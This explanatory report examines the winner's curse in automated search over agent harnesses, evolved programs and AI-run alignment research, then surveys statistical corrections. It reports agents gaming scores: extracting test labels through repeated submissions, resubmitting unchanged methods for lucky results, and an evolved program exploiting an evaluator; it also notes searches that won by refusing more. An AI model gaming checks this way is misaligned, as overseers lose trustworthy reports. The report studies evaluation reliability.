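Letting the agent change the full harness raised the score by about 80% for both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 25 games, the adaptable harness beat the fixed one on 19 and did worse on 4 with Opus 4.8, and beat it on 18 and did worse on 6 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The number of levels completed rose by less than 40%, which means much of the gain in score came from needing fewer actions.

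In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to compare small symbols and kept misreading their size. With memory alone, it spent most of 1,415 actions stuck on the second of six levels. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. On average, Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why adaptation worked on the games and not on Terminal-Bench. The games are hard enough to leave room for improvement, they are unlike what the models saw in training, and they give detailed feedback throughout. The experiments did not vary these conditions separately, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

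The agents had equal budgets of game actions but not of computation. Thinking, writing tools and running them did not count toward the budget, and the adaptable agents did more of all three. On Terminal-Bench, the comparison left out the computation used to rewrite the harness, which favoured harness evolution, but it still did not win. On ARC-AGI-3, leaving out this kind of computation favours the adaptable agents, which did win. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Against VISTA with its normal memory, the full harness improved the score by 31% for Opus 4.8 and 47% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

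The reported score for both arms is the best one reached during the run. This does little harm in a puzzle game, since a completed level really is complete. It matters more on the second set of games, from EdgeBench, which includes NetHack, a dungeon game where luck affects the result. On EdgeBench, both methods had 12 hours per game, and harness scaling raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Taking the best score inflates the results of both arms, especially the one with more variable scores or more submissions. With five games and two runs each, the EdgeBench gains are much less certain than the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

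Neither experiment produced a harness for reuse. The agent adapted to each game while playing it, so the results support giving agents the means to write their own tools. They provide little evidence about whether a harness evolved on some games would help on others.

### Code evolution and two simple baselines

Code evolution applies the same kind of loop to programs that solve a single problem. A model edits earlier programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of these go into later prompts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made the approach well known, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open alternative.

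*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared such systems with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling is best-of-N applied to whole programs. Sequential conditioned sampling generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a few that ran successfully, chosen at random, before it writes the next batch. Neither baseline uses scores to select programs until the final choice. The table compares each baseline with the specialised system.

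| Problems | Budget | Compared with | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 2 better, 2 equal, 5 worse | 4 better, 2 equal, 3 worse |
| Agents for AIME questions | About 50 agent designs | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 better, 8 worse | 6 better, 4 worse |
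| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 better, 2 worse | 8 better, 2 worse |

The paper's title fits sequential sampling better than independent sampling, which lost more often than it won on two of the four kinds of problem. The evidence for any single row is also limited. ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 per problem. Still, an elaborate system should clearly beat a one-file program if its extra parts matter, and here it did not.

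The prompt and the problem formulation mattered more than the search method. On packing 26 circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in one of three with a plain prompt. Reformulating another problem to allow a wider class of functions improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for all three methods. A paper that gives its own method a better prompt than the baseline can therefore report a gain that evolution did not produce.

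The winner's curse also affected the AIME experiment. Each candidate was a small program that answered competition questions using up to ten model calls. The searches scored candidates on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, three times each. *ShinkaEvolve*, Sakana AI's announcement of the method, reported that its evolved design significantly outperformed strong baselines on AIME. Gideoni and colleagues found that the winners of every automated search, including independent sampling, lost more than 10% in accuracy on AIME 2025. Majority voting, which involved no search, lost about 5% and scored higher than the winners on AIME 2025. The newer questions may be harder, but the winners' accuracy also fell when the researchers retested them ten times on the 2024 questions, which suggests that luck had inflated their scores during the search.

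The proposed remedy is to score every candidate with few repetitions, then rescore the top 20% with more before choosing. With this change, independent sampling found a design that did about as well on the new questions as a majority vote over ten answers.

ShinkaEvolve's developers have not disputed these results in a direct reply, and its first author, Robert Lange, helped Gideoni and colleagues with the ShinkaEvolve runs. A later paper he co-wrote, *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026), gives some evidence for evolution. Pirazzini and Lange searched for faster programs for a standard problem in statistics. On two tasks, ShinkaEvolve's program ran about 1.15 times as fast as the best of 200 independent samples. They describe this margin as small compared with either method's improvement over the starting program.

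*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) suggests that much of the benefit of evolution comes from editing the best program found so far. Its method repeatedly asks the model to do this, without an archive or other machinery. With the same number of model responses, the method beat repeated edits of the original program on two of three mathematical problems and made no clear difference on the third.

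### Rankings that change with the budget

Comparisons among evolutionary methods also depend on how many times each one runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps for each method on each task. They then calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs and steps.

On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last of the three methods with one run and first with forty. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX led with forty. This can happen because a method with a lower average but more variable results gains more from taking the best of many runs.

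The best way to divide a budget between the number and length of runs also varied by method. With a tenth of the full budget on a scheduling task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. Papers often report one to three runs of a fixed length, which may suit one method better than another.

The forty-run ranking is also uncertain because it depends on the single best program each method found. A second set of forty runs could produce a different order. More runs also make it more likely that at least one will exploit a flaw in the scorer. In a task about ordering database transactions, AdaEvolve scored 21,277, against 4,386 for EvoX. AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator did not check for missing ones. EvoX came last in the official ranking, although it was the only method whose best program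 scheduled every transaction. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found this exploit. If 5% of runs find it, a paper with three runs has a 14% chance of reporting it, and a paper with forty has an 87% chance.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Most of these comparisons give each method the same number of programs, but an evolved program takes more compute than an independent sample because its prompt includes earlier programs and grows during the search. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per evolved program and 4,000 to 6,000 per independent sample. An equal number of programs therefore gives evolution about six times the compute.

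This affects some of the evidence for evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which searches for programs to manage mobile networks, found that evolution kept improving over 64 proposals while prompting alone gained little after the first few. Prompting alone might have done better with several times as many attempts, but probably only slightly, because its results had nearly levelled off.

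Oved and colleagues repeated their comparison with equal tokens and excluded programs that exploited the scorer. Evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it did better by 23 to 28%.

Removing the exploits reduced evolution's advantage far more than matching tokens did. On the transaction task, it cut AdaEvolve's score from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to about 1.03 times, with equal numbers of programs. Matching tokens then lowered the ratio only to 1.02. Across all 15 combinations, matching tokens reduced the average advantage from 9% to 7%. Six times as many samples help little because the best score among N samples improves slowly once N is large. The comparison covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, since the researchers had too few independent samples to match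 the rest. Evolution was still improving at that point, so its advantage could grow with a larger budget.

Two of the evolutionary methods beat independent sampling by 4% on circle packing. A small percentage can be a meaningful gain on this problem, where AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement, from 2.634 to 2.63586, was only 0.07%.

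## Automated searches for better alignment methods

AI agents can now search over whole training methods. They propose a method, write the code, train a model, read the score and try again. Anthropic has published two large experiments of this kind, in April and August 2026.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April experiment worked on a problem about oversight. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this with a small model in place of the human supervisor:

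1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model on those labels. This model is called the student.
3. Train the larger model on correct labels instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak performance to the ceiling that the student covers:

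PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and they recovered nearly 80% with an improved method. They checked scores against the correct labels many times while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

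### Nine agents and one test set

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR. The weak and strong models were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction and shared its findings and code with the others. The agents could not see the correct labels, so they sent their predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

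After five days the best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The details that matter for judging this as a search are:

| Detail | April experiment |
|---|---|
| Methods and submissions scored | No limit, and no total reported |
| Data behind the 0.97 | The chat test questions that the server used throughout |
| Training seeds | 16 for a method that scored 0.93, not stated for the winner |
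| Agents' effort | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 |
| Human baseline's effort | Two people for seven days, computation not reported |

Wen and colleagues call the chat test set held-out because no method trained on its labels, but they acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned it into a validation set. Some of its questions came from different datasets than the training questions, but the server scored submissions on those too. The 0.97 was therefore measured on the same questions used to select the winning method, and nobody rescored that method on fresh chat questions.

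Luck alone is unlikely to explain most of the rise in performance gap recovered (PGR) from 0.23 to 0.97. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, accuracy is around 70%, and the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is 20 percentage points. The standard error of accuracy is then about 1.4 points, or 0.07 in PGR. The best of 1,000 equally good methods would score about 0.23 above its true PGR by chance, which is roughly a third of the rise. The actual inflation would be smaller, because methods that train the same model agree on many questions.

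The comparison with people was not matched for compute. Two people working eight hours a day work 112 hours in a week, compared with the agents' 800. The method that scored 0.93 also trained 16 students with different seeds and averaged their predictions, which reduces seed variance but requires 16 times as much training. A matched baseline would average the predictions of 16 students trained with the best human-tuned method, and Wen and colleagues do not report one.

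### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On coding questions, where the student must judge whether a program is right, agents ran the programs against tests. They also worked out which programs came from the same model and which models' programs contained more errors.

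In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model that the server scored highest, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also extracted test labels for the five questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose or fell. With unlimited submissions, this method could recover every answer to a 1,000-question test in 1,001 submissions. In the example above, the gap equals 200 questions, so five extra correct answers would add at most 0.025 to the PGR.

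Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that cheated. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Disqualifying cheats does not correct the winner's curse among the legitimate submissions.

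### Transfer to new tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then applied two of the methods found on chat data to the maths and coding tasks. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the human-tuned baseline scored about half as much. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. If the researchers chose settings by their test scores, that selection may have inflated these figures too.

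In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the best configuration improved accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on chat, not the one that had scored 0.97. The method they identify estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own preference, and trains on the corrected labels. If Wen and colleagues are right, the winning method's performance on a production model is unknown.

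### Luck, overfitting or a narrow method

The maths result rules out luck as the whole explanation, because a method that won only through chance errors on the chat questions would have no advantage on maths. How much of the 0.97 is inflation is still unknown, because measuring it would require fresh chat questions.

The method may instead be specific to the data or models used in the search. The drop to 0.47 on coding is consistent with this, but the maths and coding tests used the same two Qwen models, so they cannot show whether the method depends on those models. The Sonnet 4 test changed the model, the data and the training system at once, and apparently used a weaker method. Even the 0.94 should be read with some caution, because the maths data contained a known shortcut. Wen and colleagues warn that methods exploiting such patterns also did well on their tests with questions from other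 sources.

A method that really works, but only on some tasks, would produce much the same results. The second method relies on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those guesses are much weaker on code than on maths. Wen and colleagues attribute the Sonnet 4 result to a similarly weak signal. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the scores. A better test would be to measure the signal on several new datasets and predict where the method will work before training. Correct predictions would be evidence that the method works within a narrow scope, rather than being fitted to the original data.

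### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported on a more practical task. Agents had to train small open models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and their own scores but never saw a test question.

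For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The search maximised the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, a score the researchers call safety headroom closed. A method that closes 90% on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. A method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve.

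The table shows the best method for each failure. The last column gives the highest safety score among ideas from human researchers, who worked on seven of the ten failures.

| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 10% |
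| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 12% |

All the agents' figures are selection scores. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each. If a model scores 80% on three of them, up from a baseline of 50%, the standard error of the headroom closed is about 3.3 points, and the best of 160 equally good methods would gain almost 9 points by luck. That would be a small part of the 82% reported for deception but could be a large part of the 26% for sycophancy.

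A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported winner. Submitting slightly different versions of one method gives an agent much the same chance of a lucky score without breaking a rule, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique.

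### Which checks were independent

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is an independent check, because the method was chosen without using that benchmark. For the later tests, however, the researchers chose the leading method that scored best on the hidden benchmark, which slightly inflates that score too.

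The test on larger models is partly independent of the search. For deception, the researchers applied the chosen method to Gemma-2-9B, which is 4.5 times as large as the Gemma-2-2B used in the search. The method again made the model less deceptive than its untrained version. This required a new training run, so luck in the original run cannot explain the gain. But the researchers scored the model on the same hidden benchmark they had used to help choose the method, so any bias in that benchmark would carry over. The report plots these scores but doesn't give their values.

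Petri, an automated audit, gives the cleanest evidence because it played no part in choosing these methods. One model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran 100 audits per method and also tested a method from the middle of the leaderboard:

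| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom closed in the search | 82% | 79% |
| Petri score before training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Petri score, middle method | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Petri score, winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Share of the distance to a score of 1 | 28% | 86% |

The gain against prompt injection held up almost completely on Petri. For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap on the search benchmarks but only 28% on Petri. The two scales are not equivalent, since Petri scores a conversation by its worst moment, but the prompt injection result shows that a large gain on Petri is possible. The winning method also did no better than the middle method on deception, so the later improvement in the search may have brought nothing that Petri can detect. Chen and colleagues note that the small models may have reached their limit, or that returns may only have slowed, and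 that four audited methods per failure are too few to tell which.

Petri shares some risk of bias with the search because language models graded some of the search benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in Petri. Human ratings of a sample of conversations would be a useful further check.

### Searches on a single benchmark

In April it was still unresolved whether the search was fitting to one dataset, and the August report tests this directly. One team of agents used a single benchmark to search for a defence against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take over the model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. It also closed 69.4% on the hidden benchmark from the main experiment, so checking only that benchmark would have made the method look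 general.

Three more teams each searched on one jailbreak benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but on the benchmarks it had not used, its winning method's average change in score was within 0.03 of zero. Refusing more requests was an easy way to score well. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the headroom, while those that passed closed 28.6%.

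*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more broadly that automated research is likely to look convincing while containing systematic errors that nobody detects. Chen and colleagues reply that they use benchmarks, not fallible human judgment, to determine whether their methods work. But people still choose the benchmarks, and the single-benchmark searches show how much the results depend on that choice.

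### The cost in other abilities

Methods had to pass a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. The check rejected only clear declines, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but if each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall about one time in 1,000.

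The check on general ability also selects on noise. If two methods do equal damage, the one with the luckier score is more likely to pass, so the real losses are probably somewhat larger than the measured ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of the report, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

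### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. In its summary of the August report, Anthropic compares the 85% of the deception gap that agents closed with the 20% that people closed. The 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all six human ideas. Comparing the best with the best gives 82% for agents and 68% for people.

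Even that comparison is between the best of 163 agent attempts and the best of six human ideas. If agents and people had equally good ideas on average, with the same normal spread in scores, the best of 163 would still lead by about 1.4 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations" and do not treat the two results as directly comparable. They also trained each human idea with three seeds, while the agents submitted one model per attempt.

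The agents' cost advantage is easier to defend. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea, which comes to about $130 in model fees at $4 per agent-hour. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Neither figure includes GPU costs, and the agents used GPUs far more than the researcher did.

A better-matched experiment gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own in 30 others. With about 150 scored attempts available, the starting idea made little difference to the scores agents reached or the number of attempts they took to reach them.

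### A search on a production model

The August report also covers production models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closed 72%.

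The agent in this search was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The 65% is the best of more than 50 results, whereas the released model's 72% did not come from such a selection, so the true difference between them is probably larger than seven points. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally undergo.

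## Correcting a winner's score by calculation

Chen and colleagues' searches scored 150 or more methods for most of the alignment failures. With such a list of scores, a reader can estimate how much of the winner's lead is noise, without training or testing anything again. Statisticians have several ways of doing this, which differ mainly in what they assume about the candidates. A reader cannot confirm those assumptions from the winner's own score.

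### Shrinking the lead

Suppose that candidates' true qualities follow a normal distribution with average m and variance q², and that each score x adds independent noise with variance e². A developer then has two pieces of evidence about a candidate, the average m and the score x. The best estimate weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

estimated quality = (m/q² + x/e²) / (1/q² + 1/e²)

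Rearranging gives the shrinkage rule

estimated quality = m + R × (x − m)

where R = q²/(q² + e²) is the reliability. In the example of the sixteen prompts, the average is 70%, the winner scores 79.7% and reliability is 0.30. The rule turns the lead of 9.7 points into 2.9 and puts the winner's accuracy at 72.9%. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of q × √(1 − R), or 2.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 68% to 78%.

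Shrinking every lead by the same proportion does not change which prompt wins. The order can change if the developer tests some prompts on more questions than others. Suppose one prompt scores 80% on 50 questions and another scores 78% on 400. With the same average and spread as before, their reliabilities are 18% and 63%, and their corrected scores are 71.8% and 75.1%. The developer should therefore choose the second prompt, even though its measured score is lower.

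### Estimating reliability from the scores

Nobody knows q² in advance, but the scores contain information about it. Their variance across candidates, S², is roughly q² + e², and the developer can calculate e² from the number of questions. Subtracting one from the other gives

R ≈ 1 − e²/S²

For the sixteen prompts, e² is 21 squared points. If S² is 30, R is 0.30. But with so few candidates, S² typically varies by more than a third between experiments. In about one experiment in five, it would fall below 21, and the developer would estimate R as zero and report no gain.

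Hu and Tang tried this method on loops in which models rewrote their own instructions. Estimates from a single run with 16 selection questions had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1. The correction still worked well on average. The winners' measured leads over the other rewrites were 5.0 points too high before correction and within 0.6 points of their leads on held-out questions after it.

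The correction should subtract only the noise that differs between candidates. If all sixteen prompts are tested on the same 100 questions, the candidate-specific noise in the earlier example is only 10 squared points, and S² should be about 19. A developer who subtracts the textbook value of 21 would get a negative number and wrongly conclude that the prompts do not differ.

This procedure is a form of empirical Bayes, which means estimating the prior (the assumed distribution of true qualities) from the data. It is closely related to an estimator that James and Stein published in 1961. When N candidates have equal noise and the scores shrink towards their average, the James–Stein version replaces R with

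1 − (N − 3)/(N − 1) × e²/S²

The extra factor corrects for estimating S² from a small sample, since dividing by a noisy S² overstates the share of noise on average. For sixteen prompts with an S² of 30, the estimator keeps 39% of the lead, compared with 30% without the factor.

With four or more candidates, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the candidates' true qualities. In 1975 Efron and Morris applied Stein's method and its generalisations to baseball averages, disease rates and a computer simulation. In all three cases, the error was less than half that of the raw averages.

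The guarantee applies to the candidates as a group, so the estimate for one outstanding candidate can still get worse. If fifteen prompts have a true accuracy of 70% and one has 85%, the simple rule will typically estimate the best one's accuracy at only about 77%. Berman and colleagues describe this downward bias as a main weakness of shrinkage, along with the difficulty of estimating the spread from few candidates.

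### Why a correct prior makes selection irrelevant

The shrinkage rule contains no term for the number of candidates. A prompt that scores 79.7% gets the same estimate of 72.9% whether the developer tested only that prompt or picked it as the best of a thousand. This looks wrong because the best of a thousand seems to need a larger correction.

The statistician Philip Dawid explained in 1994 why a Bayesian estimate needs no extra correction for selecting the winner. The estimate already takes all the scores into account, and the scores determine which candidate won, so learning that a candidate won adds no information. A wider search usually produces a higher top score, and the correction is then larger because it removes a fixed proportion of the winner's lead.

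*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of drug compounds. True effects had a variance of 1 and the noise had a variance of 4, so the rule predicts that true effects rise by 0.2 for each unit of measured effect. Senn picked one of ten compounds at random in 500 runs, and the one with the highest measurement in another 500. The slope was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest measurements.

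The argument holds only if the prior is right. Suppose that the developer assumes a spread of 3 points between the sixteen prompts and therefore uses a reliability of 0.30:

| True spread | Average apparent lead | Corrected lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 points | 9.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 points | 13.3 | 4.0 | 8.4 |

A prior can also be wrong about how the candidates are related. In one of Senn's examples, the winning compound has a measured effect of 3, the other four average 1, and the prior average is 0. If the five true effects are independent draws from a known population, the estimate for the winner is 2. If the compounds are so similar that they all have the same true effect, the estimate is about 1.3. Rewordings of one instruction may also resemble each other, and the degree of resemblance is hard to estimate from a handful of scores.

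Choosing a very wide prior does not avoid the problem. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, notes that a prior that is vague about one effect still specifies an exact distribution for the whole population of effects. Establishing that distribution from data could take hundreds or thousands of known true effects.

### Tweedie's formula

With enough candidates, a developer can correct the winner's score without choosing a shape for the prior. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) studies a formula that Robbins first reported in 1956. For scores with normal noise, it is

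E(μ | z) = z + e² × d/dz log p(z)

Here z is the candidate's score, μ is its true quality, and E(μ | z) is the average true quality of candidates with that score. The variance of the noise is e², and p(z) is the density of scores across all candidates, so it is high when many candidates score close to z. The last term is the slope of the logarithm of that density.

Above the peak of the distribution the slope is negative, so the formula lowers high scores. Where the density falls steeply, many more candidates lie just below z than just above it, so a candidate that scores z is more likely to be a weaker one with good luck than a stronger one with bad luck. If the scores are normal with variance σ², the slope is −(z − m)/σ², and the formula reduces to the shrinkage rule. For the sixteen prompts it again gives 79.7 − 21 × 9.7/30 = 72.9%.

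The two methods give different estimates when true quality isn't normally distributed. Suppose quality has the same spread of 3 points but follows a two-sided exponential distribution, in which outstanding prompts are less rare. For a prompt that scores 25 points above average, the normal rule gives an estimated real lead of 7.5 points, while Tweedie's formula, applied to the correct density, gives about 15.

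Geneticists use the formula when they pick the strongest of many thousands of genetic associations. To estimate log p(z), they first divide the range of scores into intervals of equal width, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes. Sixteen scores are far too few for this. Even with thousands of scores, the estimate is least certain at the top of the range, where there are few scores and the winner always is.

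### Intervals for a winner

A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, show how to build intervals that allow for selection without assuming a prior. They treat the true qualities as fixed unknown numbers and the noise as normal with known variance.

Their conditional interval starts from the fact that a candidate can win only if its score exceeds the runner-up's. Given that it won, its score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The method tries different values for the winner's true quality and asks how often a winner with that quality would score at least as high as this one did:

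1. The value at which this happens 50% of the time is the estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. The values at which it happens 2.5% and 97.5% of the time are the ends of the interval.

If the winner is far ahead, the cut-off hardly matters and the conditional interval is close to the conventional one. If the top two are nearly tied, the winner's score lies just above the cut-off. Both a mediocre candidate and a terrible one would score there whenever they won, so the data hardly limit how bad the winner could be. Andrews and colleagues point out that the expected width of the conditional interval is infinite.

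The hybrid interval prevents this. It starts from a projection interval, which here is wide enough to cover all the candidates at once with 99.5% probability. It then applies the conditional method only to values inside that range. The table shows the results for a winner at 79.7% among sixteen prompts with independent noise of 4.6 points.

| Lead over runner-up | Conditional estimate | Conventional interval | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
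|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 66% | 71–89% | 2–87% | 63–87% |
| 2.6 points | 76% | 71–89% | 50–88% | 63–88% |
| 8 points | 79% | 71–89% | 68–89% | 68–89% |

A lead of 2.6 points over the runner-up is about average for this search. With a lead of 1 point, the conditional estimate is 66%, below the average prompt's 70%, because the method doesn't use the other scores to judge which accuracies are plausible.

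Andrews and colleagues found the same pattern in neighbourhoods chosen, across 50 American commuting zones, for how well children from poorer families do there as adults. The raw estimates put the chosen neighbourhoods 12.3 percentile points ahead on average. The hybrid method reduced this to 10.3 and the conditional method to 8.2. The average interval was 1.1 points wide with the conventional method, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional.

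In another case, correction showed that the winner's curse did not explain the winner's high result. A job-training trial at 13 sites found an earnings gain of over $6,500 at its San Jose site, but a later study of the same programme at 12 other sites found an average loss of $1,135. In simulations of such a trial, the winning site's estimated effect was too high nearly 90% of the time, by a median of almost $2,000. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting its actual result changed it by at most $3, so the programme probably did work better there.

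The conditional interval has a stronger guarantee than the hybrid. It covers the true value in 95% of the cases in which a particular candidate wins, while the hybrid's 95% coverage holds only on average over whichever candidates win. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) argues that judging drug A because it won a trial requires the stronger guarantee. The weaker one may be enough for asking whether the winning treatment's effect has changed, whichever treatment it was. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless there is a specific need for the stronger guarantee.

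Several later papers compare the hybrid with alternatives:

- *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) proposes intervals that do not need normal noise. It found that the hybrid's intervals were less erratic than the conditional method's but grew with the number of candidates.
- *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compared the two in simulations with normal noise, and the hybrid's intervals were narrower on average in every setting.
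- *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid never quite returns to the conventional interval, even when the winner stands out, because it spends part of its error allowance on the projection step.

The assumption of normal noise matters for small benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. In simulations of such benchmarks, Berman and colleagues found that the hybrid's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The intervals from their own method, which is based on empirical likelihood, contained it close to 95% of the time. This method keeps the values that a statistical test doesn't reject, and it doesn't assume a particular distribution for the outcomes.

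### When a correction helps a decision

Berman and colleagues separate three quantities that discussions of the winner's curse often mix. Suppose that the winning prompt scores 80% and has a true accuracy of 73%, while the best prompt in the pool has a true accuracy of 75%:

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective winner's curse | Winner's score − winner's true quality | 7 points |
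| Global winner's curse | Winner's score − best candidate's true quality | 5 points |
| Regret | Best candidate's true quality − winner's true quality | 2 points |

The first quantity, which this report calls inflation, always equals the sum of the other two, the global curse and regret. Inflation matters to someone forecasting how the chosen prompt will perform. The global curse matters to someone who will keep experimenting and wants to know how good the best option is. Regret depends only on which candidate the developer picks.

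No correction was best for all three in their simulations, which mostly compared two treatments with 20 to 100 participants in total. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. This method splits the data in half, picks a winner on each half, scores it on the other half and averages the two results. When the treatments differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the raw score was best or nearly best on every measure.

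The prompts in most searches are much closer to tied. A difference of 3 percentage points between prompts with about 70% accuracy is less than 0.07 standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer.

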